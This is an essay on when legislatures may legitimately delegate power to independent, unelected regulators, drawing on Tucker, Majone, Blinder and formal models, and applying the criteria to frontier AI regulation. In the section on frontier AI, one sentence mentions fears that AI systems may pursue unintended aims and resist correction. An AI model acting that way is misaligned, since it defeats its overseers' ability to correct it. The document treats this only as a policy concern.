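# When Power May Legitimately Be Delegated to Unelected Regulators, and Whether Frontier AI Risk Meets the Conditions

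## Delegation, independent agencies and frontier AI

Democracies leave many binding decisions to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates, and regulators decide what a water company may charge or which medicines a pharmacy may sell. In most cases, an elected legislature delegated the power by statute and can, at least in law, take it back. *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) recounts how governments have delegated on a large scale since the 1980s. Critics complain that elections now settle too little. Political theorists and economists have tried to work out when such delegation is acceptable, and much of their thinking grew out of the debate on central banks. Governments now face the same question about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that develop them.

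### Principals and agents

Delegation is a conditional and revocable grant of decision-making power from one body (the principal) to another (the agent). The political scientists Hawkins, Lake and colleagues hold in *Delegation under anarchy* that a principal must be able both to grant the power and to withdraw it. The US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that power alone does not make it the president's principal. If Congress authorises the president to design environmental regulations and can later cancel that authority, it is the principal for those regulations. Campaign donors, newspapers and courts influence officials but are not principals in this sense.

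Parliamentary democracies delegate power through a chain. Voters choose legislators, ministers draw their powers from parliament, and statutes fix how far officials may use their own judgement. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) studies bodies that stand partly outside this chain. They hold public authority of their own, but voters do not elect their heads and elected politicians do not manage them. Politicians may create such bodies because they lack expertise or the time to write detailed rules, or because they want someone else to take the blame for an unpopular policy. They may also face a commitment problem, where they would later have reason to abandon a policy that they and the public now want kept. Low inflation is the textbook case, because a government close to an election gains from a short boom even if inflation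 follows.

The reason for delegating affects the agency's design. According to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, politicians who want to bind their successors will grant the agency wide powers and keep few means of overruling it, while those who want a range of policies to choose from as they go along will keep strong controls. With AI, a government may want both to bind itself against later pressure to relax safety rules and to keep room to change course as it learns more about the technology, but one agency cannot fully satisfy both aims.

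Every principal risks agency slack, which is action by an agent that the principal would not want. Slack is possible because monitoring or correcting an agent takes resources. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into shirking (the agent makes too little effort) and slippage (the agent moves policy towards its own preferences). They also distinguish discretion from autonomy. A principal grants discretion deliberately, by setting a goal and letting the agent choose the method. Autonomy is the agent's remaining freedom to act once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little autonomy.

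A principal may also struggle to recover a power that is revocable on paper. Thatcher and colleagues compared courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America and found that elected politicians often attacked these bodies but seldom made lasting cuts to their formal powers, and quite often enlarged them. Politicians who wanted to restrain a body tended to use controls they already had, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. A legislature that creates a new regulator should therefore expect the original terms to last a long time.

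### Degrees of independence

An independent agency is a public body that is free to use its powers to pursue a goal set by law, without day-to-day direction from elected politicians. In *Unelected Power*, the former central banker Paul Tucker (2018) lists the protections that insulate it: the agency controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have job security, and politicians do not renegotiate its budget every year. Agencies can have some of these protections and lack others, so independence comes in degrees, as Tucker's American examples show.

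The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is an executive agency, a regulator that a minister or president can direct, so that an elected person answers for what it does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, is what Tucker calls semi-independent. Congress votes on its budget each year and can use that vote to press for policy changes. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a commentary on the book, adds that SEC commissioners have open party allegiances and that by convention the chair resigns when a new president takes office. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has the full set of protections, including a budget that neither Congress nor the president controls.

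Some U.S. agencies in the middle of Tucker's scale have become less independent since he drew it up. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Neither case concerned the SEC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. If so, the semi-independent commissions have moved much closer to the EPA's end of the scale, although Congress still controls their budgets.

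Other countries make different choices about which agencies are independent. Tucker counts Britain's financial conduct, communications and utility regulators as independent agencies, whereas the German constitution formally allows almost none apart from the central bank. He argues that how insulated a US agency is usually depends on the balance of political forces when Congress set it up, and rarely on principle.

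### Goals and instruments

Even a fully insulated agency need not set its own goals. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) distinguishes goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose how to pursue its aims. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government specified its goals precisely but let the bank decide how to reach them. A central bank ordered to increase the money supply at a given rate would have neither.

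Tucker argues that independent agencies should have instrument independence but not goal independence. Vague laws make the two hard to separate. Congress has told the Federal Communications Commission to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", and energy regulators to ensure that charges are "just and reasonable". Officials who must apply such language end up choosing goals as well as instruments, even if nobody intended that.

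Debelle and Fischer found that, across industrial countries since 1962, output losses in recessions were on average larger where the central bank was more independent. This is a correlation among a small number of countries and does not show that independence caused the losses. But any central bank that fights inflation has to decide how much lost output to accept, and they did not think a bank isolated from political pressure should make that decision alone. For this reason, they cared who sets the bank's goal, and they wanted the bank to have a clear mandate and answer for its actions.

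An AI regulator's independence would likewise depend on what the statute specifies. Officials who only apply a test and a pass mark written into the statute have neither goal nor instrument independence. If the legislature fixes an acceptable level of risk and the officials devise the tests, they have instrument independence. If the statute only tells them to keep AI "safe", they also have to decide how safe, which is a large part of the goal.

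### Legitimacy

Legitimacy here means the reason people accept a system of government even when its policies fail or they disagree with its decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes one sense of the word as people's beliefs about political authority. The normative sense concerns whether that authority deserves acceptance. Tucker's approach is somewhere between the two, since he tests institutions against ideas of democracy, the rule of law and constitutional government that citizens of Western democracies already share. An opinion poll could not settle whether an institution passes, and a theory that no actual public shares would be little help.

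Voters who blame an elected government for a recession can vote it out without turning against democracy itself. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker points out that they cannot vote out unelected officials, even after a failure as large as the financial crisis. He warns that people may slowly lose trust in government as a whole unless the delegation follows principles that the public broadly understands.

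Legality alone does not prevent this. A legislature can pass a valid statute, the agency can follow every required procedure, and the courts can check that it did, yet citizens may still have had no say in the policy. Tucker's example is American competition law, where judges replaced one school of economic doctrine with another. The change was lawful and altered high policy for the whole economy, but elected representatives did not make it.

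Effectiveness is also separate from legitimacy. An agency could prevent every accident in its field but impose expenses or limits on freedom that the public never agreed to. It could also fail badly and keep its legitimacy if people still thought it had been the right body for the job. Thatcher and colleagues similarly distinguish objecting to a decision from objecting to the institution that made it. A politician may attack an interest rate rise while accepting that the central bank should set rates. They add that, in practice, a body that keeps making unwanted decisions may lose support.

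### Frontier AI and the decisions a regulator would take

Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model may write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. The legal article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples of developers. The most serious fears are about catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or very large damage from an AI model (each law or bill sets its own threshold). A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into the computers that run a power grid. People also fear that AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend and resist correction, or that whoever controls the strongest systems will gain unchecked power. But frontier AI could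 also bring large benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work, which clumsy regulation could delay or prevent.

A regulator with full powers over frontier AI would have to take at least five decisions:

- Which models and companies the rules cover. The threshold could rest on the computing power used in training, on what a model can do, or on the size of the developer. A low threshold burdens small firms and universities, and a high one may miss a dangerous model.
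- What tests a model must face, who runs them, and whether they take place before release only or also while the developer uses the model internally.
- What level of risk is tolerable, given what society would lose by forgoing the model.
- When to block, delay or withdraw a release, and how strong the evidence must be.
- Whether to limit the speed of development itself, including work on models that nobody has yet asked to release.

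Technical knowledge helps with all of these, but most with the tests. Testers may be able to estimate how much a model would help a novice who wanted to make a pathogen, but they cannot derive from that estimate how much help is too much. The power to block a release is an instrument only if somebody else has already set the tolerable risk. Otherwise, officials set it themselves each time they approve or refuse a model. Limits on the speed of development raise still broader questions, because they affect who benefits from AI and how soon, as well as a country's position relative to its rivals.

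### Regulation without an independent agency

Tucker's conditions for delegating to an independent agency, among them a clear goal and settled public preferences, concern who should decide, so a field too political for such an agency may still be one the state should regulate. If a task cannot meet the conditions, giving it to an independent agency creates a legitimacy problem that no redesign can fix, and Tucker calls keeping it under political control "sensible". But if a task could meet them, keeping it under political control means society forgoes the benefits of a credible commitment.

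A legislature can write duties and thresholds into a statute and leave enforcement to an ordinary department and the courts. Or it can set up an executive agency whose minister may overrule it and must defend it in parliament. The US government unit that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is already part of the Commerce Department. Experts can play a strong role in any of these arrangements. Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies independence, since an expert body can publish its advice and let an elected politician decide.

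Giving regulators discretion does not require insulating them from political control either. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for supervision, in which officials have powers to gather information from companies and considerable freedom in how they respond. It considers this justified only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials such freedom, and supervision could work in practice. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. Someone could accept that conclusion and still want the supervisors to answer to a minister.

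Under political direction, a minister may approve a risky model because its developer is a large employer or a national champion, or because an election is near. This is the commitment problem, and it is the best reason to consider insulating at least part of the work from political control. The five decisions need not all go to the same body. A legislature could set the tolerable level of risk by statute and give a minister the power to block releases, while an agency more insulated from both runs the tests and publishes the results.

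## The criteria proposed for delegating to an independent agency

The temptation ministers may feel to relax AI safety rules before an election is not enough to justify handing those rules to officials whom voters cannot remove, because politicians face similar temptations in almost every field. Tucker's *Unelected Power* gives the fullest account of which tasks should be delegated. It sets out seven conditions for deciding whether to delegate to an independent agency (the delegation criteria) and five rules for setting one up (the design precepts).

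### The argument behind the criteria

In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) takes as one possible benchmark a detailed code that an elected legislature passes and the courts apply case by case. Anyone who prefers a different arrangement has to justify it. One justification is that a regulator, unlike a court, can consult the public on the principles it develops. This is a reason to have a regulator but not to make it independent, because a regulator under a minister could consult the public just as well.

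Expertise does not justify independence either, because experts can advise without deciding. In the Mercatus Center interview *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, Tucker recalls that for roughly half a decade in the 1990s the Bank of England published its advice and its view of the economy while the government still set interest rates. Majone (1998) adds in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and that parliamentary committees and ministries hire experts when they need them. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot be the whole reason governments delegate.

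However, expert advice cannot make a politician's promise believable. Suppose inflation has been 10% for years and the government announces that it will now be 2%. Workers and employers who doubt this agree on wage rises that assume 10%. The government must then either cause a recession to bring inflation down or accept 10%, and politicians facing an election will probably accept it. Everyone would have been better off if people had believed the promise.

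Majone describes the same problem in water and electricity. A company cannot move its network after building it, so politicians may be tempted to win votes by forcing prices below cost. Investors who foresee this will not build enough. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from forcing prices down in this way.

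Unelected officials might break the promise too, and Tucker criticizes economists for mostly assuming that they won't. He argues that officials will stick to the goal if they care more about their reputation for achieving it than about popularity or their next job. Formal models of officials' incentives rest on a similar idea. But nobody can praise or blame officials for their record on a vague goal, so Tucker calls a promise to pursue one "hardly commitment at all".

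Politicians have trouble keeping promises throughout government, so a commitment problem alone could justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies. In his essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker therefore adds limits based on democratic values. Citizens of representative democracies do not want unelected officials to make big choices about distribution or basic values. Also, if an agency exists to commit the state to the people's purposes, the people must first have debated those purposes, mainly through their legislature.

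### The seven criteria

Money and Banking reprints the full list from Tucker's book. A legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. **It can specify the goal.** Otherwise nobody knows what the agency has promised.
2. **Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.** A country should not tie itself to a purpose that its voters still dispute.
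3. **There is a problem of credible commitment.** Without one, the public gives up political control and gets little in return.
4. **People have good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and there are experts outside the agency.** Outsiders must be able to challenge its methods and judge its results.
5. **The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or materially shift political power.** Those choices belong to people whom voters can remove.
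6. **The legislature can oversee the agency's work and, separately, judge whether the whole arrangement is working.** Only the legislature can amend or end the arrangement.
7. **Society can give officials the kind of esteem that ties them to the goal.** Officials who do not care what others think of them have little reason to keep to it.

Britain's inflation target is an example of a specified goal. Parliament told the Bank of England to pursue price stability and required the government to define it numerically. The target is now 2%. If ministers had chosen 10%, someone could have taken them to court, because 10% inflation is not price stability. The US Federal Reserve chose its own 2% target, so Tucker gives the American system only a "half-pass" on this criterion. When Tucker sat on the Bank's interest-rate committee, members argued about where the economy was heading but never about the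 objective.

The public's preferences must be stable, and agreement among experts is no substitute. Tucker argues that American climate policy fails this condition. Many people wanted the EPA to be independent so that a new president could not reverse its policies, but many others were happy with the reversal. In contrast, almost nobody wants high inflation or more frequent financial crises.

The criterion on distribution restricts an agency's choices about who gains and who loses, not the distributional effects of its policies. After the financial crisis, central banks bought large volumes of bonds and other assets to support the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing. The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster, in a review of Tucker's book, cites a Bank of England estimate that its purchases added about £3,000 to the wealth of the poorest tenth of households and an average of £350,000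 to that of the wealthiest. Tucker accepts that the policy had such effects, but he does not think central bankers set out to decide whom to help. He would object if they chose to support house prices in Alabama and hold them down in Manhattan.

The requirement for outside experts is meant to ensure real debate. If a field had only two experts and one of them ran the agency, the public would hear one policymaker and one critic, with nobody to judge between them. Formal oversight can also be weak. Tucker thinks the US House committee that oversees the Fed is too big, because a central banker can easily get through a hearing where dozens of members each get a few minutes.

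### The design precepts

A task that meets the criteria still needs a well-drafted statute. Most importantly, the statute should set a monitorable objective, stated clearly enough that legislators and the public can tell whether the agency is meeting it. Tucker uses the legal distinction between a rule and a standard. A rule might require banks to hold capital of at least a given percentage of their assets, while a standard might require them to hold enough to stay safe under stress. He accepts that officials often need standards when they regulate companies, since companies find ways round detailed rules. But the agency's own objective should be a rule, such as an inflation rate of 2%.

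Legislators must also understand the objective. Tucker doubts that they could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, on which most formulas for setting interest rates depend, but he expects they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. Even a precise AI risk threshold would fail this requirement if only specialists could interpret it.

If the agency has several goals, the statute must rank them strictly, so that officials pursue the second only as far as the first allows. The Bank of England must deliver price stability first and support a healthy economy subject to that. The SEC has to protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital, but these goals are not ranked, so a new president can change policy by appointing a chair who weighs them differently. A statute that required an AI regulator to promote both safety and innovation without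 ranking them would have the same defect.

Other precepts protect the people and companies the agency regulates. Under the principle of proportionality, its rules may not interfere with individual rights more than its objective requires. Tucker sees a problem with blanket limits on how much people may borrow against their homes or incomes, because less invasive measures exist. The agency also may not create crimes, bring prosecutions or impose ruinous fines. The limit on fines doesn't cover an order to withdraw a frontier developer's main model, but the same worry would seem to apply, because such an order could cost the company more than many fines.

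Tucker also wants the statute to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. If officials find that they have the legal power to do something legislators never remotely contemplated, they should try to consult elected representatives before using it. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done this. Only the legislature, or ministers using powers it has delegated to them, should be able to extend the agency's powers, and nobody should be able to suspend its independence without a legal measure that the legislature and the public can see.

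### Which failures reform can fix

Tucker combines the principles with the question of who holds the power now:

| | Meets the principles | Could meet them | Cannot meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegated to an independent agency** | Legitimate, and improves welfare | Legitimacy problem that reform can fix | Legitimacy problem that reform cannot fix |
| **Under political control** | Not applicable | Society forgoes a benefit | Sensible |

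One cell does not apply because the principles include the design precepts, and a body under political control cannot satisfy precepts that require insulation.

It is difficult to judge whether a task that fails today could pass after reform. A legislature can rewrite a vague statute or rank its goals, but it cannot legislate away voters' disagreement about what the statute is for. That disagreement may still fade with time. In the late 1970s, American opinion polls showed that the public was fed up with inflation, and Tucker credits that mood with making it politically possible for Paul Volcker's Fed to bring inflation down. A field can therefore move from the right-hand column to the middle one as opinion settles, and a government that keeps it under political control for now can revisit the decision later.

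### Three American agencies against the criteria

Few agencies meet every condition. In 2018, the economists Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, writing for Money and Banking, assessed three American financial agencies against Tucker's criteria.

The Federal Reserve did best, with some clear weaknesses. Congress gave it several goals for monetary policy without ranking them, but the Fed has explained publicly how it interprets them, so outsiders can monitor its choices and results. Its work to keep the financial system resilient is much harder to monitor. The law does not specify how much resilience the public wants, much of the evidence is confidential information about individual banks, and officials negotiate with foreign regulators in private. Crisis tools such as large asset purchases are also less well understood than interest rates and may have larger distributional effects. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz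 still thought the commitment problem serious enough to justify independence, but wanted tighter limits on emergency lending and unconventional tools.

The SEC's two jobs call for different degrees of insulation from politics. For most of its history, the agency mainly enforced rules on what companies must disclose, which posed no serious commitment problem, so it had little need for full insulation. Since the financial crisis, it has also played a large part in keeping the financial system stable. Politicians have a motive to interfere with that work, because a booming market pleases voters and donors. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz asked whether the United States should separate the two jobs, as Britain did in 2012.

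The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the financial crisis, fitted the criteria worst. Consumer protection is politically contentious, neither the policies nor the tools were settled, and it was unclear how a legislature should judge the bureau's performance. Yet the bureau had almost complete control of its budget, which came directly from the Fed. This did not keep politics out, and after the 2016 election the president's budget director took over as acting head and the bureau's direction changed sharply.

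Tucker treats every criterion on his list as necessary, but Cecchetti and Schoenholtz let a strong commitment problem make up for an imperfect mandate and weak monitoring. An AI regulator's supporters could ask for similar treatment. Although it is only one case, the consumer bureau is a warning to them that legal insulation may not last beyond the next change of government if the parties disagree about an agency's purpose.

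### How other accounts draw the line

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, also began with central banks but wanted more delegation. In his 1997 essay *Is Government Too Political?*, he observed that the usual case for the Fed's independence applies just as well to tax, health or environmental policy. At first this made him doubt that the Fed should be independent, but he then decided that the case was sound and that Congress might extend the model to other fields.

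Blinder considers whether a decision depends more on technical knowledge or on values, how long its effects take to appear, and whether it affects most citizens alike or singles out particular groups. He is torn over decisions that single out groups, because they attract the most damaging lobbying, which is a reason to give them to experts, but deciding who should lose is a value judgement that belongs to politicians. Tucker would leave such decisions with politicians.

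Blinder uses tax policy to illustrate a compromise. Congress would set the goals, including how the burden should fall on different groups, and an independent authority would work out the details. Congress could either give the authority limited powers to decide or vote yes or no on the whole package. It had already used a similar procedure to close military bases. A legislature could treat AI rules the same way, with experts drafting the package and elected members taking responsibility for it.

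Majone, like Tucker, thinks credible commitment is the main reason to delegate, and he relies on narrow tasks to make delegation legitimate. Elected politicians can give an agency powers but not their own legitimacy, so the agency has to earn its own through results and fair procedures. People can judge the results if the agency's objective is narrow and specific. But a narrow decision may still have wide consequences, as when an environmental rule puts people out of work, and Majone thinks elected politicians should then be able to overrule the agency openly.

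Majone's model is German merger control. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the economics minister may still approve it for the sake of the wider economy, but must first obtain the opinion of a separate independent commission. The minister's interference is public, so it is rare. Majone warns that an agency is not really independent if politicians can overrule it too easily, and that it loses legitimacy if they can hardly overrule it at all. Tucker's precepts also allow political overrides, as long as the statute provides for them and ministers use them openly.

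Thatcher and Stone Sweet focus on why politicians delegate rather than whether they should. They define an agency's "zone of discretion" as the powers it has received minus the controls that politicians can use to constrain or reverse its decisions. The evidence is not fully consistent with their view that politicians keep fewer controls when they want to bind their successors. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that legal constraints on the European Commission were generally more associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency.

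Governments also copy one another. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that Western European countries made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low and independence was becoming the accepted model. The existence of an independent agency is therefore only weak evidence that its task meets Tucker's criteria, and this would also apply to an AI regulator copied from a neighbouring country.

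### Two objections

Many regulators that people broadly accept would fail Tucker's test. A review of his book in The American Interest calls the criteria demanding and "perhaps rarely satisfied", citing the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress created the agency in 2008 with a single head and no need for annual funding votes, and gave it the conflicting goals of extending home ownership, limiting risk and protecting financial stability. In Tucker's defence, the review argues that legislators will keep delegating regardless of what theorists write, so the criteria are best read as a guide to good practice and a way to find the worst cases. Many apparent counterexamples, including the EPA and the SEC, also do not have to pass the test because they are not fully independent by Tucker's definition.

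Van 't Klooster counts between 17 and more than 40 separate conditions in Tucker's principles and finds it implausible that failing any one of them, such as the ban on ruinous fines, makes an agency illegitimate. Tucker argues that an agency that meets all the conditions can withstand the main democratic objections. Van 't Klooster notes that this shows the conditions are sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary. His reasoning seems right. Failing a criterion then counts against insulating an agency, but how much depends on the criterion. A need to make large distributive choices should count for much more than a flaw in the rules on fines.

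The other objection is that all regulation involves values, so no agency could satisfy the ban on value choices. Blinder concedes that two central bankers with identical forecasts may vote differently because one cares more about unemployment. Van 't Klooster adds that nothing clearly prescribes how much unemployment a central bank should accept to bring inflation down. Tucker himself accepts that no neat line separates politics from administration. He answers that the legislature should make the big value choices and write them into the mandate, so that officials do not have to make them case by case.

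This answer works only as far as legislators can foresee the choices. Van 't Klooster points out that they cannot rewrite a mandate often without undermining the agency's independence, so the mandate can give only general guidance. The criterion still holds, but as a matter of degree. A legislature may be able to settle most of the important trade-offs beforehand in a slow-moving field, but frontier AI models may change so much between statutes that officials end up settling those trade-offs themselves.

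Some of the criteria are less troublesome for frontier AI than others. A commitment problem is easy to imagine. A legislature's capacity for oversight and a society's habit of honouring good officials depend at least as much on the country as on the technology. It is much less clear whether a statute could express AI safety as one objective, or whether the available tests could show if a regulator was achieving it. It is also unclear whether the public has settled how much risk it will accept, or whether officials could regulate the companies without making large choices about who gains and who loses.

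## Formal models of when unelected officials should decide

Tucker expects independent officials to keep to a clear goal because they value their reputation. Several economists have modelled when such incentives work. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares a politician who seeks re-election with a bureaucrat who seeks a reputation for competence, to determine which of them a society should put in charge of a task if it had to choose before anyone knew who would gain. Other models assume different motives and sometimes reach the opposite answer, notably on whether unelected officials should do work that is hard to monitor.

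### Reputation and re-election

In the simplest version, the result of a policy is the policymaker's ability plus his effort, and everyone benefits equally from a better result. The policymaker dislikes effort, and dislikes each extra unit more than the last. He decides how hard to work before he learns how good he is at the task. The public sees the result but cannot tell ability from effort, and cannot write a contract that ties his pay to performance.

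The bureaucrat's reward depends on how able other people think he is. Economists call this motive career concerns because a good reputation leads to better jobs, although Alesina and Tabellini also include pride and legacy. Observers know roughly how hard such officials work and attribute the rest of the result to ability. Working as hard as they expect therefore doesn't make the bureaucrat seem abler than he is, but he would look incompetent if he slacked. He works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the value of the improvement in his reputation.

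The politician keeps his job if the result is at least as good as voters would expect from an average replacement. Exceeding that threshold brings him no further benefit. Effort helps him only by making him more likely to reach it, and effort makes less difference when the result depends heavily on things he does not control.

Luck also affects most policies, so the model adds random noise to the result. If a good reputation and political office are each worth 1, the reward for one more unit of effort is:

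- for the bureaucrat, var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise));
- for the politician, 1 / √(2π × (var(ability) + var(noise))).

Some values show how quickly noise weakens both incentives:

| Variance of ability | Variance of noise | Bureaucrat's reward for effort | Politician's reward for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
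| 25 | 99 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring makes both policymakers work less and is no reason to prefer the politician. But their formulas imply that enough noise will leave the politician with the stronger incentive, whatever office and reputation are worth. This is because the bureaucrat's reward shrinks in proportion to the total variance, while the politician's shrinks only with its square root. With an ability variance of 1, the politician's incentive becomes stronger once the noise variance passes about 5.3. This supports Tucker's demand for a monitorable objective.

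The absence of catastrophes would be a very noisy measure of an AI regulator's performance, because a year without one might be due to good regulation, careful developers or luck.

The last row of the table shows what could offset this. If people are very unsure how able an official is, they learn more about him from each result, so he tries harder to impress. The same uncertainty discourages the politician, whose re-election then depends more on chance. Alesina and Tabellini therefore favour bureaucrats for technical tasks, where ability varies widely. Their argument is that bureaucrats have more reason to appear able, and it does not assume that bureaucrats are more able. Fellow specialists can also judge technical work better than voters can, which reduces the noise. Designing tests for dangerous capabilities fits this description well, but deciding how much danger to accept does not,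 because specialists have no special ability to recognise a good answer.

### Redistribution, changing preferences and lobbies

Alesina and Tabellini model redistribution as a policy that produces a benefit to be divided among three voters. The politician needs only two votes, so he gives two voters half each and the third nothing. Those two know what they will get from him but not whether a challenger would include them. They may therefore re-elect him even if he is incompetent, which gives him less reason to work hard. The bureaucrat's reputation depends on the size of the total benefit, so he works as hard as before.

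Voters would prefer the bureaucrat if the law could make him divide the cake equally. If he would divide it arbitrarily, cautious voters would prefer the politician, who always looks after two of the three. India's independent Finance Commission shares revenue among the states by preset criteria such as relative poverty. A study that Alesina and Tabellini cite found its transfers closer to the official aims of fairness than those of a second commission made up of politicians. Tucker's ban on large distributive choices may therefore be too strict where a legislature can write the formula. But it is hard to see what formula would divide the costs of AI rules between large developers, small ones and the businesses that use their models.

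Alesina and Tabellini (2004), an earlier and longer version of the paper, also considers voters whose priorities may change. A bureaucrat keeps to the mission set by law even if voters come to care more about something else, while a politician follows the voters. The politician's flexibility is more valuable when preferences are less certain and voters dislike risk, which is why Alesina and Tabellini would leave foreign policy to politicians. A mission to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons might keep officials working on that danger after the public had become more worried about another. Elected politicians could reset the mission periodically, as the British government does with the inflation target, though not so often that the agency loses its independence.

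Politicians are also better at compensating people who lose from a policy. An official whose job is to build the best possible highway has neither the authority nor the incentive to compensate the people whose property it damages. A politician who wants their votes will find a way to pay them, though he puts less effort into the road because his re-election now depends on pleasing several groups. Likewise, an AI agency might delay a model for good safety reasons but could do little for the companies whose plans depended on it. A government could offer them money or change another policy in their favour.

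In Alesina and Tabellini's model, an interest group can influence a bureaucrat only with bribes, which are illegal, but it can also give a politician lawful campaign contributions. The politician is therefore easier to capture where courts are strong and campaign money sways voters, which favours delegating to the bureaucrat. Their example is utility regulation, where a supplier has a great deal at stake and consumers' long-run interest is easy to identify. Frontier AI also involves a few companies with a great deal at stake, which is a reason to insulate their regulator from electoral politics. But the public's long-run interest in AI is harder to identify, because delaying the technology also has drawbacks.

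### The commitment problem in AI policy

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, as in Tucker's inflation example, a politician cannot credibly promise to keep inflation low because voters also judge him on unemployment. Society can solve this by making a central bank accountable for inflation alone, or by giving it a stricter mission than voters would otherwise choose.

AI policy has a similar problem if developers act on what they expect the government to do. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test from next year. A developer that believes this will spend money on making its next model pass. A developer that expects a waiver will spend the money on making the model more capable, and will reach the deadline with an unsafe model that is useful and in demand. Enforcing the test would then do much more harm than if the developer had prepared, so the minister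 is more likely to grant a waiver. Officials whose reputation depended on applying the test would have less reason to grant one, and developers who knew this would prepare.

Companies may also need protection from governments. Once a developer has paid for data centres and training, a minister could win votes after a scare by imposing rules that make the investment worthless. Majone describes this danger for water and electricity companies. An agency committed to a stated level of risk could reassure both investors and the public.

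But changing a policy does not always break a promise. If new tests show that models are safer than expected, a government should relax its rules. If a rival country pulls ahead and voters decide they would now rather accept more risk than fall behind, their preferences have changed, and an independent agency that kept the old rules would be keeping a promise the public no longer wanted kept. The commitment problem therefore seems real for waivers, because people can foresee the pressure and agree beforehand to resist it. It is a much weaker reason to insulate decisions about the pace of AI development or the tolerable level of risk.

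A related problem is that safety rules impose costs immediately, while their benefits may come after the next election. Alesina and Tabellini think officials look further ahead than politicians, partly because their terms often outlast the electoral cycle and they can still be blamed for a short-sighted policy years later. They add that an official can help without making the decision. A watchdog that tells voters what the government is doing makes short-sighted policies less rewarding. The European Commission has done this by drawing voters' attention to excessive deficits, even when governments were not fined.

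An AI agency could do the same by publishing its test results before the minister decides. This would help if ministers were hiding risks from voters, but not much if voters knew the risk and also wanted the waiver once the product was ready. In that case only someone who could refuse the waiver would make the original threat believable.

### Professional esteem among AI regulators

The career-concerns model works only if officials have an audience that judges them on the goal the law gave them. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in a later draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, give several reasons to expect this. The legal goal is the obvious standard for outsiders to use. Staff are likely to resist a leader who pursues personal ambitions instead of that goal, and agencies tend to appoint people with a talent or enthusiasm for the task. A central banker is therefore unlikely to neglect inflation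 to become known for books on international relations.

AI regulators may have a less suitable audience, because their possible future employers include the companies they regulate. Those companies may value technical skill, contacts or a reputation for being accommodating more than a record of blocking models. Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge in a footnote that the prospect of a lucrative private job can work like a bribe, especially for technical experts. A law could ban former officials from working for developers for some years, but in the model this would also lower the market value of officials' talent, and therefore their effort, unless public honours or academic standing made up the difference.

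Peers would also need to agree on what counts as success. Central bankers broadly agree that inflation should be low and stable, but AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If an official refused to approve a model, one group of researchers might admire him and another might despise him. He might then care more about his own group's opinion than about the statute.

Professional esteem could constrain the officials who measure risk more than those who decide how much risk society should accept. Other scientists can often repeat a test, and after a model's release they can see whether it has the abilities the testers reported or dangerous ones the testers missed. They can therefore judge the testers' work without waiting for a disaster.

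### Pandering when voters learn slowly

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, instead assume that an official wants to leave a legacy by choosing the policy she believes in, and also enjoys holding office. She knows which of two policies is better for the public, while voters only have an opinion. She may not share the public's interests. If she must face an election, she may pander by choosing the popular policy even when she knows it is wrong.

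Suppose officials take two decisions, one before the election and one after it. The popular policy is the right one 60% of the time, and 80% of officials share the public's interests. The elected official cares more about staying in office than about getting her way on the first decision. Maskin and Tirole's formulas then give the expected number of right decisions out of two:

| Who decides | Right decisions |
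|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.2 |
| Elected official, if voters learn nothing before the election | 1.4 |
| Official who never faces election (a "judge") | 1.6 |
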